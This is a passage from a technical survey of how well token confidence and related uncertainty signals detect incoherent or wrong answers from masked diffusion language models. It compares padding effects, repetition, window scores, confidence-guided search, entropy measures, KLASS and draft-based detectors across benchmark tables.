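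$$1-\bar c\approx s\,(1-a).$$

If an answer's text fills a quarter of the available positions and end-of-text tokens with confidence near 1 fill the rest, the gap between the mean confidence and 1 is about a quarter of what it would be for the text alone. Averaging only the tokens before the first end-of-text token avoids this problem.

Padding can also damage the answer itself. A decoder that can fill any position can commit end-of-text tokens at the end of the row before it has written anything, and the answer then has to fit into the remaining space. To prevent this, LLaDA's developers suggested skipping every position where end-of-text is the most probable token, unless that is true of all the masked positions.

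Berrayana and colleagues measured the size of this effect. The table shows accuracy (%) without and with the fix, using ordinary confidence decoding at one token per step.

| Benchmark | LLaDA-8B, without | LLaDA-8B, with | Dream-7B, without | Dream-7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.5 | 63.8 | 37.8 | 80.6 |
| MATH500 | 19.2 | 27.2 | 7.6 | 37.2 |
| HumanEval | 15.2 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 53.7 |
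| MBPP | 22.6 | 39.0 | 45.4 | 56.8 |
| Trip planning | 10.1 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| Sudoku (cells) | 37.1 | 39.6 | 71.9 | 70.1 |
| Countdown | 45.4 | 36.3 | 53.5 | 54.7 |

Seven of the eight results on maths and programming improve by more than ten points. Sudoku and Countdown hardly benefit, probably because their rows have only 81 and 24 positions, which leaves little room for padding. LLaDA scores nine points lower on Countdown, and the paper doesn't explain why.

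Berrayana and colleagues report accuracy, not mean confidence, so we don't know how much the mean was inflated in these runs. But the decoder chose the tokens that cut the answers short for their high confidence. Without the fix, the commit-time mean over all positions could be very high simply because the answer was cut short.

### Repetition

Repeated text is also easy to predict. Suppose a sentence of 20 tokens has a mean confidence of 0.85, and the model then repeats it four times with a mean confidence of 0.99. The overall mean rises to 0.962, though the repeats add no information. A leave-one-out score has the same weakness, because masking a token in one copy leaves it visible in the others.

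A small masked diffusion model can drift this way when a search follows its certainty too closely. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Entropy*, tested MDLM, which has about 130 million parameters, on texts of 1,024 tokens. They measured variety by how evenly a text spreads over different tokens:

$$D=-\sum_k\frac{L_k}{L}\log\frac{L_k}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text and $L_k$ is the number of times token $k$ occurs. A text that repeats a single word has $D=0$, and $e^D$ is the number of equally common tokens that would give the same $D$.

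Ordinary sampling gave $D=5.45$, equivalent to about 233 tokens. A greedy search compared several continuations at each stage and kept the one that gave the lowest uncertainty over the remaining masks. With two candidates, $D$ fell to 5.17, and with sixteen it fell to 4.40. The most thorough search, which also kept eight partial texts, reached 3.84, equivalent to about 47 tokens. $D$ depends only on token counts, so it can't show whether whole sentences recur, but such a narrow vocabulary makes heavy repetition likely.

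### Averages over the weakest stretch

One alternative to the whole-answer mean is an average over only the tokens with the lowest confidence. For example, one 200-token answer might have a confidence of 0.94 at every token, while another has 180 tokens at 0.98 and a run of 20 at 0.60. Their whole-answer means are nearly equal, at 0.94 and 0.942, but the averages over their 20 lowest-confidence tokens are 0.94 and 0.60.

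Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tried this on autoregressive models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. They argue that averaging over a whole solution can hide a breakdown at one step. Their token confidence isn't the probability of the chosen token. It depends on the $k$ most probable tokens at each position, whichever one the model writes:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

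With $k=2$, two tokens with probability 0.5 each give $C_i = 0.69$, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, so a higher value means one token dominates. $C_i$ was averaged both over the whole solution and over a sliding window of up to 2,048 tokens. One score is the mean of the lowest tenth of the window averages. The tail score is the average over only the last 2,048 tokens.

For each problem, the experiment sampled 512 solutions, kept either the 90% or the 10% with the highest scores, and chose an answer by a vote among those kept, weighted by confidence. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the chosen answers on three maths competitions.

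| Model and competition | Plain vote | Weighted by mean | Tail, 90% / 10% kept | Weakest windows, 90% / 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME25 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 81.3 / 87.4 | 81.0 / 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 / 83.9 | 69.9 / 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT25 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.4 / 62.9 | 63.2 / 63.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME25 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.8 / 99.9 | 96.9 / 98.1 |
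| GPT-OSS-120B, BRUMO25 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 89.9 / 89.4 | 85.3 / 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 92.9 / 90.5 |

DeepSeek-8B gains a lot, Qwen3-32B gains nothing here, and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes loses. The comparison also seems unfair to the mean, because it used the mean only to weight votes and never to filter solutions. Filtering to the top tenth by the mean might have produced some of the same gains. The scores themselves are better evidence, since on HMMT25 the weakest-window and tail scores separated right solutions from wrong ones more clearly than the mean did.

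The windows would have to be much shorter for masked diffusion models, whose answers often have only a few hundred tokens. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used 64-token windows when it applied these measures to a small autoregressive model's answers to GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. A window can also be too short, since ranking LLaDA's answers by their single least confident token worked worse than ranking them by the mean.

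Padding and repetition add confident windows but can't raise the score of the weakest one. Padding can distort the tail score, though, because the last positions in a masked diffusion model's row may contain only end-of-text tokens. No window score reveals an error when the model is confident in the wrong token, as with the carry digits that LLaDA committed at 0.96 confidence.

### Searching for confident answers

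Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use confidence to steer generation. Their method develops several partial answers side by side, four by default:

1. Start with four fully masked rows of equal weight.
2. In each row, run a step of confidence decoding, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
3. Multiply each row's weight by the confidences of the tokens it has just committed.
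4. Rescale the weights $w_i$ to add up to 1 and compute $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is 4 when the weights are equal and 1 when a single row has all the weight.
5. If this number is below 2, draw four new rows from the old ones, with probabilities equal to their weights. Confident rows tend to get copied and the others tend to disappear.
6. Continue until no masks remain, and return the row with the highest weight.

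Suppose each row has just committed its first two tokens.

| Row | Confidences | Weight | Average copies after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.72 | 2.88 |
| B | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Step 4 gives 1.78, so the method draws again, and row A will probably fill most of the places. This search counts a token's probability twice, once when the decoder samples the token and once in the weight. Apart from the effect of the reveal order, the search therefore favours sequences roughly in proportion to the square of their probability.

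With answers of 256 tokens, average accuracy over GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP rose from 49.3% to 52.1% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 51.9% to 56.4% for Dream-7B. But the baseline was a single answer sampled at temperature 1, and decoding without randomness (temperature 0) often does better. The choice of temperature matters on the two benchmarks that have figures for both settings.

| Model and benchmark | One answer, temperature 1 | One answer, temperature 0 | Search with four rows |
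|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, MATH | 38.2 | 39.8 | 41.8 |
| LLaDA-1.5, MBPP | 40.4 | 42.6 | 44.2 |
| Dream-7B, MATH | 41.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Dream-7B, MBPP | 42.0 | 48.2 | 48.6 |

Dream's gain on MBPP shrinks from 6.6 points to 0.4 against the better baseline, and the other gains are between 1.6 and 2.8 points. In a separate comparison on Dream, choosing the most confident of several independent answers raised the four-task average from 53.2% to 55.5%, and the search raised it to 57.5%. On GSM8K, though, a majority vote (81.9%) beat both the search (78.9%) and choosing by confidence (77.4%).

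Luo and colleagues also show a solution in which greedy decoding produced the contradiction that 3 Blinkets equal 7 Blinkets, then built on it. The search found the right conversion. This is the hoped-for improvement, but it is a selected example, and they didn't count contradictions across answers.

### Does perplexity under another model measure coherence?

The largest improvement that Luo and colleagues report is in generative perplexity. With the search, MDLM's score fell from 46.8 to 25.8 on texts of 1,024 tokens, where lower is better. A second model, GPT2-Large, reads the finished text $x$ from left to right, and the score depends on the probability it gives each token:

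$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_{\text{GPT2}}(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The improvement means that GPT2-Large gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 3.9% instead of 2.1%. So MDLM's token confidence is being checked against GPT2-Large's average token confidence. This is more independent than using MDLM's own confidence, because MDLM didn't select tokens for their probability under GPT2-Large. But padding the text with predictable tokens or repeating sentences also improves perplexity.

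Chen and colleagues' greedy search lowered perplexity from 68.5 to 7.9, but the variety of the output collapsed. The human-written texts in MDLM's training data have a perplexity of 14.8, so the repetitive output scores better than human writing. *DiLaDiff* (Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues, 2026) warns that redundant text can make generative perplexity misleading, so it also reports token entropy.

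Luo and colleagues did the same and found that entropy fell only from 5.33 to 5.15, which they take as evidence against a collapse. That seems right for four rows. But with 16 rows, perplexity fell further, to 20.5, and entropy fell to 5.00. If this is the same measure as $D$, the equivalent number of common tokens fell from about 206 to 148. Human text has an entropy of 5.44, so the search makes the text less varied than human text even as it brings perplexity closer to the human level.

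Another check is MAUVE, which scores the similarity between a collection of generated texts and a collection of human ones from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues used it on less aggressive searches than the greedy one, and MDLM's score rose from 0.059 to about 0.09, which makes it less likely that their gains come from repetition alone. But neither MAUVE nor perplexity measures contradiction, so a fluent text in which 18 guitar strings become 12 would barely affect either.

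### Denoising Entropy

The signal behind Chen and colleagues' searches is Denoising Entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the tokens it hasn't written yet. At step $t$, they average the entropy $H$ of the predictions over the set $M_t$ of masked positions, and then average over all $T$ steps:

$$h(z_t)=\frac{1}{|M_t|}\sum_{i\in M_t}H\bigl(p_i(\cdot\mid z_t)\bigr),\qquad H_{\text{path}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h(z_t)$$

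Unlike a commit-time score, Denoising Entropy includes the positions that the decoder defers. Chen and colleagues use it in two methods. The first generates several complete answers and keeps the one with the lowest $H_{\text{path}}$. The second works like the search above. At fixed intervals, it copies the partial answers with low $h$ and drops others.

In MDLM's texts, $H_{\text{path}}$ and the logarithm of generative perplexity correlated at about 0.85, so these two measures of predictability agree. The accuracy of LLaDA-8B-Instruct is more informative. Chen and colleagues used the PC-Sampler decoder, which favours early positions as well as confident ones, and gave each method five attempts per question. The figures are percentages.

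| Choice among five | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA | Countdown | Sudoku | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.3 | 33.9 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 41.1 |
| Highest sum of log confidences | 79.5 | 34.2 | 28.4 | 37.3 | 27.8 | 41.4 |
| Lowest path entropy | 79.9 | 35.1 | 28.8 | 42.3 | 28.3 | 42.9 |
| Entropy-guided copying | 81.4 | 35.8 | 29.0 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 43.2 |

The second row is the most relevant to mean token confidence. All five answers have the same number of positions, so if the sum covers every position, it ranks them exactly as the geometric mean would. Choosing by the sum was barely better than picking at random. Path entropy did better, but about 70% of its gain over a single PC-Sampler answer came from Countdown. On LLaDA-1.5, both entropy methods raised the average from 43.4% to 44.8%.

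Chen and colleagues' theory also implies that a path's entropy can be too low. They prove that the model's output can match real text only if its expected path entropy matches the entropy on real text. They argue that choosing among a few candidates is unlikely to yield a path that is too certain, since the model rarely produces extremely repetitive paths by itself. For normally distributed entropies, their formula allows five candidates only if the model's average entropy is at least 1.8 standard deviations above that of real text. They don't report whether LLaDA meets this condition.

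### Better single answers, fewer different ones

Favouring confident tokens has a cost that a single answer doesn't reveal. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, analyse a decoder that commits a token only where the most probable option has a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the entropy at such a position is at most

$$h_V(\delta)=-\delta\log\delta-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)+\delta\log(V-1).$$

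The perplexity of the answers, as scored by the model during generation, is therefore at most $e^{h_V(\delta)}$, so the model assigns high probability to the tokens it generates. The entropy of all the answers it can produce is also at most $h_V(\delta)$ per token, so the output is less varied. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\delta=0.05$, this limit equals about 2.1 equally likely choices per token.

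This limit is loose. Over 200 tokens, 2.1 choices each would still allow about $10^{64}$ texts, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the decoder misses right answers. The experiments test that with Pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 out of 32 answers are right, Pass@1 is 6% and Pass@16 is 76%. A model can therefore be unreliable in single attempts and still solve most problems over 16 attempts. The table gives Pass@1 and Pass@$k$ for LLaDA-8B, in percent, with $k$ up to 16.

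| Decoding | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 34.9 / 46.5 | 41.0 / 57.3 | 48.4 / 64.5 |
| Entropy | 29.4 / 60.6 | 38.7 / 67.0 | 44.4 / 75.1 |
| Margin | 28.6 / 59.4 | 35.0 / 61.0 | 45.1 / 71.6 |
| Random order | 25.1 / 63.0 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 27.9 / 68.5 |
| Fang and colleagues' sampler | 36.0 / 70.0 | 38.5 / 69.5 | 46.9 / 77.8 |

On MATH500, confidence decoding is almost ten points better than random order with one attempt but 16.5 points worse with several. On HumanEval, however, random order is worse on both measures. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between the confidence, entropy and margin criteria, although confidence has a much lower Pass@$k$ than the other two. This may be because this version of confidence decoding samples a token first and keeps it only if its probability is high, which discards unusual choices. The other two pick a position first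 and keep whatever token they sample there.

Fang and colleagues' sampler draws several candidate tokens for a position, runs the model with each one, and favours those that make the remaining masked tokens easier to predict. This takes more computation, but the results show that variety and accuracy don't have to conflict.

The narrowing also makes agreement between repeated answers a weaker sign of reliability, because the decoder may keep producing the same line of reasoning.

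### Why selection weakens the score

A high mean token confidence is good evidence of coherence only if incoherent answers rarely score that high, and choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts gives them more chances to do so. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model answers every easy question coherently and contradicts itself on every hard one. Each attempt has an 80% chance of a high score on an easy question and a 20% chance on a hard one, and the decoder returns the attempt with the highest score.

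| Attempts per question | High score, easy questions | High score, hard questions | Coherent answers among those with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 59% | 63% |
| 16 | 100% | 97% | 51% |

The answers are no better or worse than before, but after 16 attempts a high score is almost uninformative. Real scores also carry some information about attempts at the same question, so selection can improve the answers, as it did for Luo and colleagues. But much of LLaDA's ranking seems to come from differences between questions, and selection erases that part.

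Confidence still carries some information. Among the four rows left at the end of Luo and colleagues' search, the one with the highest accumulated confidence was the most accurate on GSM8K and HumanEval. They call the score useful but imperfect for choosing between those rows. Because this compares rows within one question, it doesn't show that a high score separates good final answers from bad ones across questions.

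Even ordinary confidence decoding involves some selection, because it records each token's confidence at a step chosen because that confidence was high. With a threshold of 0.9, nearly every answer has a commit-time mean above 0.9, except where no token passes the threshold and the decoder has to commit one anyway. Training that favours confident positions, such as PUMA, can strengthen the effect. Using the score after a search would require recalibrating it on answers from the same search, with the same number of attempts.

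## Which other signals catch what the mean misses, and at what cost?

Mean token confidence uses one probability per token, but a masked diffusion model predicts every masked position at every step. Each step therefore yields a complete draft of the answer, and the drafts can differ. The model can also answer the same question several times. Vazhentsev and colleagues turned this information into uncertainty scores and compared them with older ones.

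Four of their eight datasets contain questions (GSM8K, MMLU, TriviaQA and CoQA, which has questions from conversations), two contain texts to summarise, and two contain sentences to translate. They tested three masked diffusion models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (LLaDA-1.5, Dream-7B and ReFusion) and DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion.

### Four sources of uncertainty

In the formulas below, a higher value means a more doubtful answer. The first, $u_{\text{commit}}$, is the commit-time score with logarithms and a minus sign.

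The next counts changes of prediction. Let $\hat x_i^{\,t}$ be the most probable token at position $i$ in step $t$. Then

$$u_{\text{change}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat x_i^{\,t}\neq\hat x_i^{\,t+1}\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the tokens differ and 0 if they don't. In the run that produced "There are 26 strings.", the model predicted "24" in the first step and "26" afterwards. That is one change over five tokens, or 0.2.

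Draft distance compares whole drafts $\hat x^{\,t}$ with the final answer $x$:

$$u_{\text{draft}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D(\hat x^{\,t},x)$$

$D$ is the difference in meaning, measured with a version of RoBERTa trained to rate how similar two texts are. If $D$ is 0.1 for "There are 24 strings." and 0 for the two later drafts, the draft distance is 0.033.

The last source is agreement between repeated samples. One way to measure it is to replace the drafts in the previous formula with $M$ separately generated answers. Kernel Language Entropy (KLE) instead compares the samples with one another. It puts their similarities in a matrix, scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ add up to 1, and computes $-\sum_j\lambda_j\log\lambda_j$. The result is close to 0 when all the samples mean the same thing and equals $\log M$ when they have nothing in common.

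### Which signals rank answers best?

Each cell in the table gives the average PRR over the eight datasets, followed by the PRR on GSM8K. "Model calls" is the number of steps the decoder took, which rises when few tokens reach the confidence required to commit them. EigenScore measures how widely repeated samples spread in the model's internal representations.

| Signal | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
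|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-time | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.25 |
| Prediction changes | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.38 |
| Model calls | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.35 | 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.39 |
| Draft distance | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.15 / −0.02 | 0.16 / −0.09 |
| KLE | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.30 / 0.18 |
| EigenScore | 0.34 / 0.45 | 0.39 / 0.58 | 0.31 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 0.72 |

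The commit-time score does well for a signal that needs no extra computation. On LLaDA-1.5, its average is only 0.03 below KLE's, and it clearly beats KLE on GSM8K. These signals are still modest. For DiffusionGemma, the commit-time score has an average PRR of 0.30 and an average AUROC of 0.635.

GSM8K is the most relevant dataset here, because the parts of a worked solution must fit together. Draft distance is almost useless on it for all four models, probably because the similarity model compares overall meaning, and a draft with 24 strings means nearly the same as one with 26. Early drafts of a long solution are also rough whether or not the final result is right.

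EigenScore does much better on GSM8K, especially for DiffusionGemma, so repeated samples can contain information that a single run's confidence doesn't. The number of model calls, like the Monte Carlo sum, may do well on GSM8K partly because it reflects answer length, since longer answers need more steps.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using draft distance. They prove that its expected value can't exceed the model's training loss, assuming the model is perfectly calibrated and $D$ is 1 for texts with different meanings and 0 otherwise. Under these assumptions, a draft with probability $p$ is wrong with probability $1-p$, which is never more than $-\log p$, and the training loss is an average of such logarithms. The bound applies to the average over real texts, so a small draft distance doesn't show that a particular answer is right.

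### Is the final pass the best reading?

Li and colleagues found that LLaDA's final-pass score ranked GSM8K answers better than any score they took during denoising. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't run a final pass. Their closest measure used probabilities from the last denoising step, when the last tokens to be committed are still masked.

These last-step scores did badly. On LLaDA-1.5, the average PRR was 0.11 for the summed logarithms, 0.09 for their mean and 0.15 for the mean entropy, compared with 0.33 for the commit-time score. The best of the three reached 0.28 on Dream, 0.22 on ReFusion and 0.20 on DiffusionGemma, below the commit-time score on each model.

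This doesn't refute the result for the final pass, because the last step also did badly in Li and colleagues' tests. But they didn't test the commit-time score, which did far better than the last step here, so we don't know whether the final pass beats it.

### Multiplying two signals

An older method for autoregressive models, CoCoA, multiplies an uncertainty score based on probabilities by the disagreement between repeated samples. Vazhentsev and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models by using drafts in place of samples. Their D-CoCoA has a local and a global version:

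$$u_{\text{local}}=u_{\text{commit}}\cdot u_{\text{draft}}^{\text{block}},\qquad u_{\text{global}}=\bar u_{\text{MC}}\cdot N\cdot u_{\text{draft}}$$

The local version computes the draft distance for each block of the answer and averages the results. In the global version, $\bar u_{\text{MC}}$ is the negated Monte Carlo estimate per token, and $N$ is the number of model calls.

If one answer has a commit-time uncertainty of 0.2 and a draft distance of 0.3, and another has 0.4 and 0.05, their products are 0.06 and 0.02. The first answer therefore counts as more doubtful, although commit-time uncertainty alone would rank the second as more doubtful. The product can also miss a very uncertain answer, because a draft distance near zero keeps the product low even when commit-time uncertainty is high.

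The local version added 3.9 trillion arithmetic operations per GSM8K answer to those needed for generation, compared with 1,870 trillion for KLE. On TriviaQA, the figures were 0.2 and 95 trillion. The local version also added roughly a hundredth as much running time as the strongest sampling methods. Its average PRR on LLaDA-1.5 was 0.35, close to KLE's 0.36 and the 0.38 of the best sampling method, a version of CoCoA that uses the Monte Carlo likelihood.

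The gain over the commit-time score alone is much less impressive, and on GSM8K there is usually none:

| PRR on GSM8K | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-time alone | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D-CoCoA, local | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| D-CoCoA, global | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Weighting early drafts more heavily brought the local version back to 0.30 on LLaDA-1.5. Adding one sampled answer to the draft comparison raised it to 0.31. Either change only matches the commit-time score alone. D-CoCoA is a reasonable choice for translations and short answers, but for worked maths solutions the simpler score is usually as good or better.

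Detectors trained on answers already marked right or wrong don't necessarily do better than untrained scores. Two detectors designed for diffusion models, TraceDet and DynHD, averaged 0.28 and 0.29 on LLaDA-1.5, below the untrained commit-time score, even though their training answers came from the same datasets. Newer methods also use the entropy of each token at each step. *DeMTS* (2026) trains a detector on these values, while *TRE* (2026) combines them into a score without training. Both look for false or unsupported content rather than contradictions.

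### Calibration and a second model's opinion

The commit-time score had the lowest average ECE (0.14) of the methods that Vazhentsev and colleagues compared on LLaDA-1.5. Local D-CoCoA had 0.15 and KLE had 0.26. On GSM8K, the commit-time score's ECE was 0.02, which looks very different from the 31% that Li and colleagues reported for LLaDA's final-pass score.

The two figures aren't comparable. Vazhentsev and colleagues first rescaled each score so that the most doubtful answer in a dataset got 0 and the least doubtful got 1. For example, uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become confidences of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. If the last uncertainty were 2.1, the confidences would be 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0. One extreme answer changes the confidence of two others, so a low ECE after this rescaling is weak evidence that the raw probabilities are trustworthy. This ECE also varied greatly between datasets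 and was 0.37 on TriviaQA.

They also tested whether GPT-2's perplexity could identify bad answers. Its average PRR was 0.05, and on three of the eight datasets, filtering by perplexity tended to discard the better answers first. Perplexity correlated moderately with quality only for translations, where fluency is a large part of quality.

### Predictions that settle down

Confidence at one step doesn't show whether a prediction has been stable. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *KLASS*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a position's predictions in consecutive steps:

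$$d_i^{\,t}=\sum_v p_i(v\mid z_t)\,\log\frac{p_i(v\mid z_t)}{p_i(v\mid z_{t-1})}$$

The KL divergence between a position's token probabilities at one step and the next is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If a position has two candidates and their probabilities move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.23. The KLASS decoder commits tokens whose confidence is above one threshold and whose last two divergences are both below another, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. If no token qualifies, it commits the most confident ones.

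On maths and programming problems, correct answers by LLaDA and Dream had lower average divergence at commitment than incorrect ones. The table compares accuracy (%) using KLASS, a plain confidence threshold of 0.9, and one token per step.

| Model and decoder | MATH500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, one token per step | 31.4 | 75.1 | 39.6 | 46.7 |
| LLaDA-8B, confidence threshold | 31.6 | 75.2 | 37.8 | 47.1 |
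| LLaDA-8B, KLASS | 33.8 | 76.5 | 40.9 | 47.9 |
| Dream-7B, one token per step | 38.0 | 79.6 | 58.5 | 63.8 |
| Dream-7B, confidence threshold | 41.8 | 73.7 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| Dream-7B, KLASS | 43.2 | 79.4 | 59.4 | 64.6 |

The calculation adds less than 0.21% to the time per step. But KLASS also takes more steps than the plain threshold (156 against 75 for Dream on GSM8K), which may explain much of its lead over that decoder. When LLaDA committed only the most stable of the eligible tokens in each step, its accuracy on MATH500 fell to 29.0%. If stability reliably indicated correctness, this more cautious version should have done at least as well.

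Kim and colleagues also prove that, in a well-trained model, a wrong prediction must change at some point as the rest of the text approaches a correct solution. If the model currently prefers the wrong token by a margin $\beta$, the right one should eventually win by $\gamma$, and the model's probabilities are within $\delta$ of correct ones, then over $M$ steps

$$\text{average divergence}\;\ge\;\frac{2\Delta^2}{M^2},\qquad \Delta=\tfrac12\max(0,\;\beta+\gamma-2\delta).$$

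This guarantee is weak in practice. $\Delta$ can't be larger than 1, so with 45 steps the guaranteed average is below the decoder's strictest threshold of 0.001. The theorem also assumes that the surrounding text becomes correct. In the mazes where a whole stretch of the path was missing, the wrong cells had wrong neighbours, so nothing would have forced the predictions to change. The signal would probably also miss a wrong digit at the head of a long carry chain, since a local rule can give the same confident digit at every step until the model commits it.

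### Results that change along the way

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, track only the final result in each draft. They group the drafts by result and compute the temporal semantic entropy:

$$\mathrm{TSE}=-\sum_k P_k\log P_k$$

$P_k$ is the total weight of the steps whose drafts give result $k$. If a run has 64 equally weighted steps, and 16 drafts give 28 while the other 48 give 26, the entropy is 0.56. If every draft gives the same result, the entropy is 0. On GSM8K, MATH500, SVAMP and Countdown, answers that ended up right generally had lower entropy.

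The drafts also contain right results that the model later replaces with wrong ones. With room for 128 tokens, LLaDA-8B's final answer was right on 68.5% of GSM8K problems, but the right result appeared in at least one draft on 80.5%. With 512 tokens, the gap was much smaller, 78.2% against 80.3%. In one run, the draft had the correct result, 25, at step 55, but this had changed to 2 by step 64. A final-pass score can't detect such a change because it is computed only from the finished text.

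Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each run has many drafts that could hit the right number. A vote over the drafts that gives late steps much more weight recovered only a small part of the gap, raising accuracy from 68.5% to 70.1%. With 256 tokens, the same vote raised accuracy from 76.3% to 78.7%, but a vote that weighted every step equally lowered it to 73.4%. Early drafts are so poor that stability over the whole run means little by itself.

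Wang and colleagues also used low entropy as a training reward, without any information about which answers were right. Accuracy rose by an average of 24.7 percentage points on Countdown but by at most 2.0 on GSM8K. Entropy on the benchmarks fell after training. A model trained this way may also stick to its wrong results more consistently, so the signal would need retesting before anyone used it to detect errors.

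Changes of prediction can also help to choose between two models. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* runs LLaDA-1.5 and Dream side by side and regularly passes the more promising partial answer to both. Choosing the partial answer with fewer prediction changes in its final-answer positions gave 83.5% on GSM8K and 48.6% on MATH500, compared with 82.7% and 47.0% when choosing by top probability. Top probability did better on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning (74.0% against 72.9%). Stability was therefore slightly better on maths, but neither signal is clearly better across tasks.

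All of these methods track predictions without checking the logic between them. For example, the flawed solution to the strings problem states that three guitars have 16 strings but still gives 26 as the final answer. It would look perfectly stable if 26 appeared in every draft.

### Does one run predict whether others will agree?

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute because it needs several complete answers. If a single run could show that other runs would give different answers, most of that compute would be unnecessary. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) tested this with the base and instruction-trained versions of Dream and LLaDA-8B. Each of the four models answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks 20 times, for a total of 32,000 runs.

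Let $S(t)$ be the share of the final answer that the model has committed by time $t$, where time runs from 0 to 1. The area under this curve, averaged over the runs, measures how early a model settles on its answers:

$$c_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{r=1}^{20}\int_0^1 S_r(t)\,dt$$

A one-token answer has an area of 0.5 if the token is committed halfway through. The spread across runs is the entropy $H$ of the 20 final answers, which is 0 when they all match.

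Early settling was associated with less disagreement. After adjusting for model and benchmark, $H$ was 0.022 lower for each 0.1 increase in $c_{\text{within}}$. The link was weaker for answers of more than one token (0.009), and on GSM8K it was too weak to distinguish from zero. There is thus little evidence that early settling is related to disagreement in multi-step maths, where internal consistency matters most.

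The study then tested how well classifiers could predict whether the remaining runs would give more than one answer. A classifier given only the model and the benchmark had an AUROC of 0.753. One that used the share of the answer committed at four moments of a single run reached 0.854. Using the final answers of five runs gave 0.891, and adding the timing information raised that by 0.040. At least on this mixture of tasks, one run can therefore replace some but not all repeated sampling.

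Runs can agree on a wrong answer, however. In 418 of the 1,600 combinations of model and question, the model settled early and at least 90% of its runs agreed. The most common answer was wrong in 78 of these, or about 19%. In 77 of the 78, all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer, and 12 questions produced such a failure in at least two models. Amador Díaz López graded final answers and didn't look for contradictions, but the result shows that sampling can miss consistent errors. A model that confidently applies a local rule can make the same error every time, and more samples then only make the error look more reliable.

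### Checking the answer itself

Every signal so far measures how the model behaves while it writes. An outside check instead tests the text against rules that don't depend on the model.

Sudoku is the easiest case because a program can check that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once and that the original clues are unchanged. A full grid that passes is consistent, whatever its confidence. Similar programs could recompute 2437 + 3565 and reject 5002, or follow a path through a maze and find the gap that leave-one-out repair did not fix.

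Word problems are harder, because a program first has to extract the calculations from the prose. It also matters which check it then performs:

| Solution | Recompute each calculation | Trace each number to its source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 strings per violin; 10 + 18 = 28 | Passes | Passes |
| 18 turns into 12; 8 + 12 = 20 | Passes | Fails: nothing produced 12 |
| 3 × 6 = 16; "so there are 26" | Fails | Fails: 8 and 16 don't produce 26 |

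Recomputing the sums misses the solution in which 18 turns into 12, because 8 + 12 is 20. Finding that contradiction requires knowing that 18 and 12 both refer to the guitar strings. The solution with five-string violins is false but consistent, so it correctly passes both checks.

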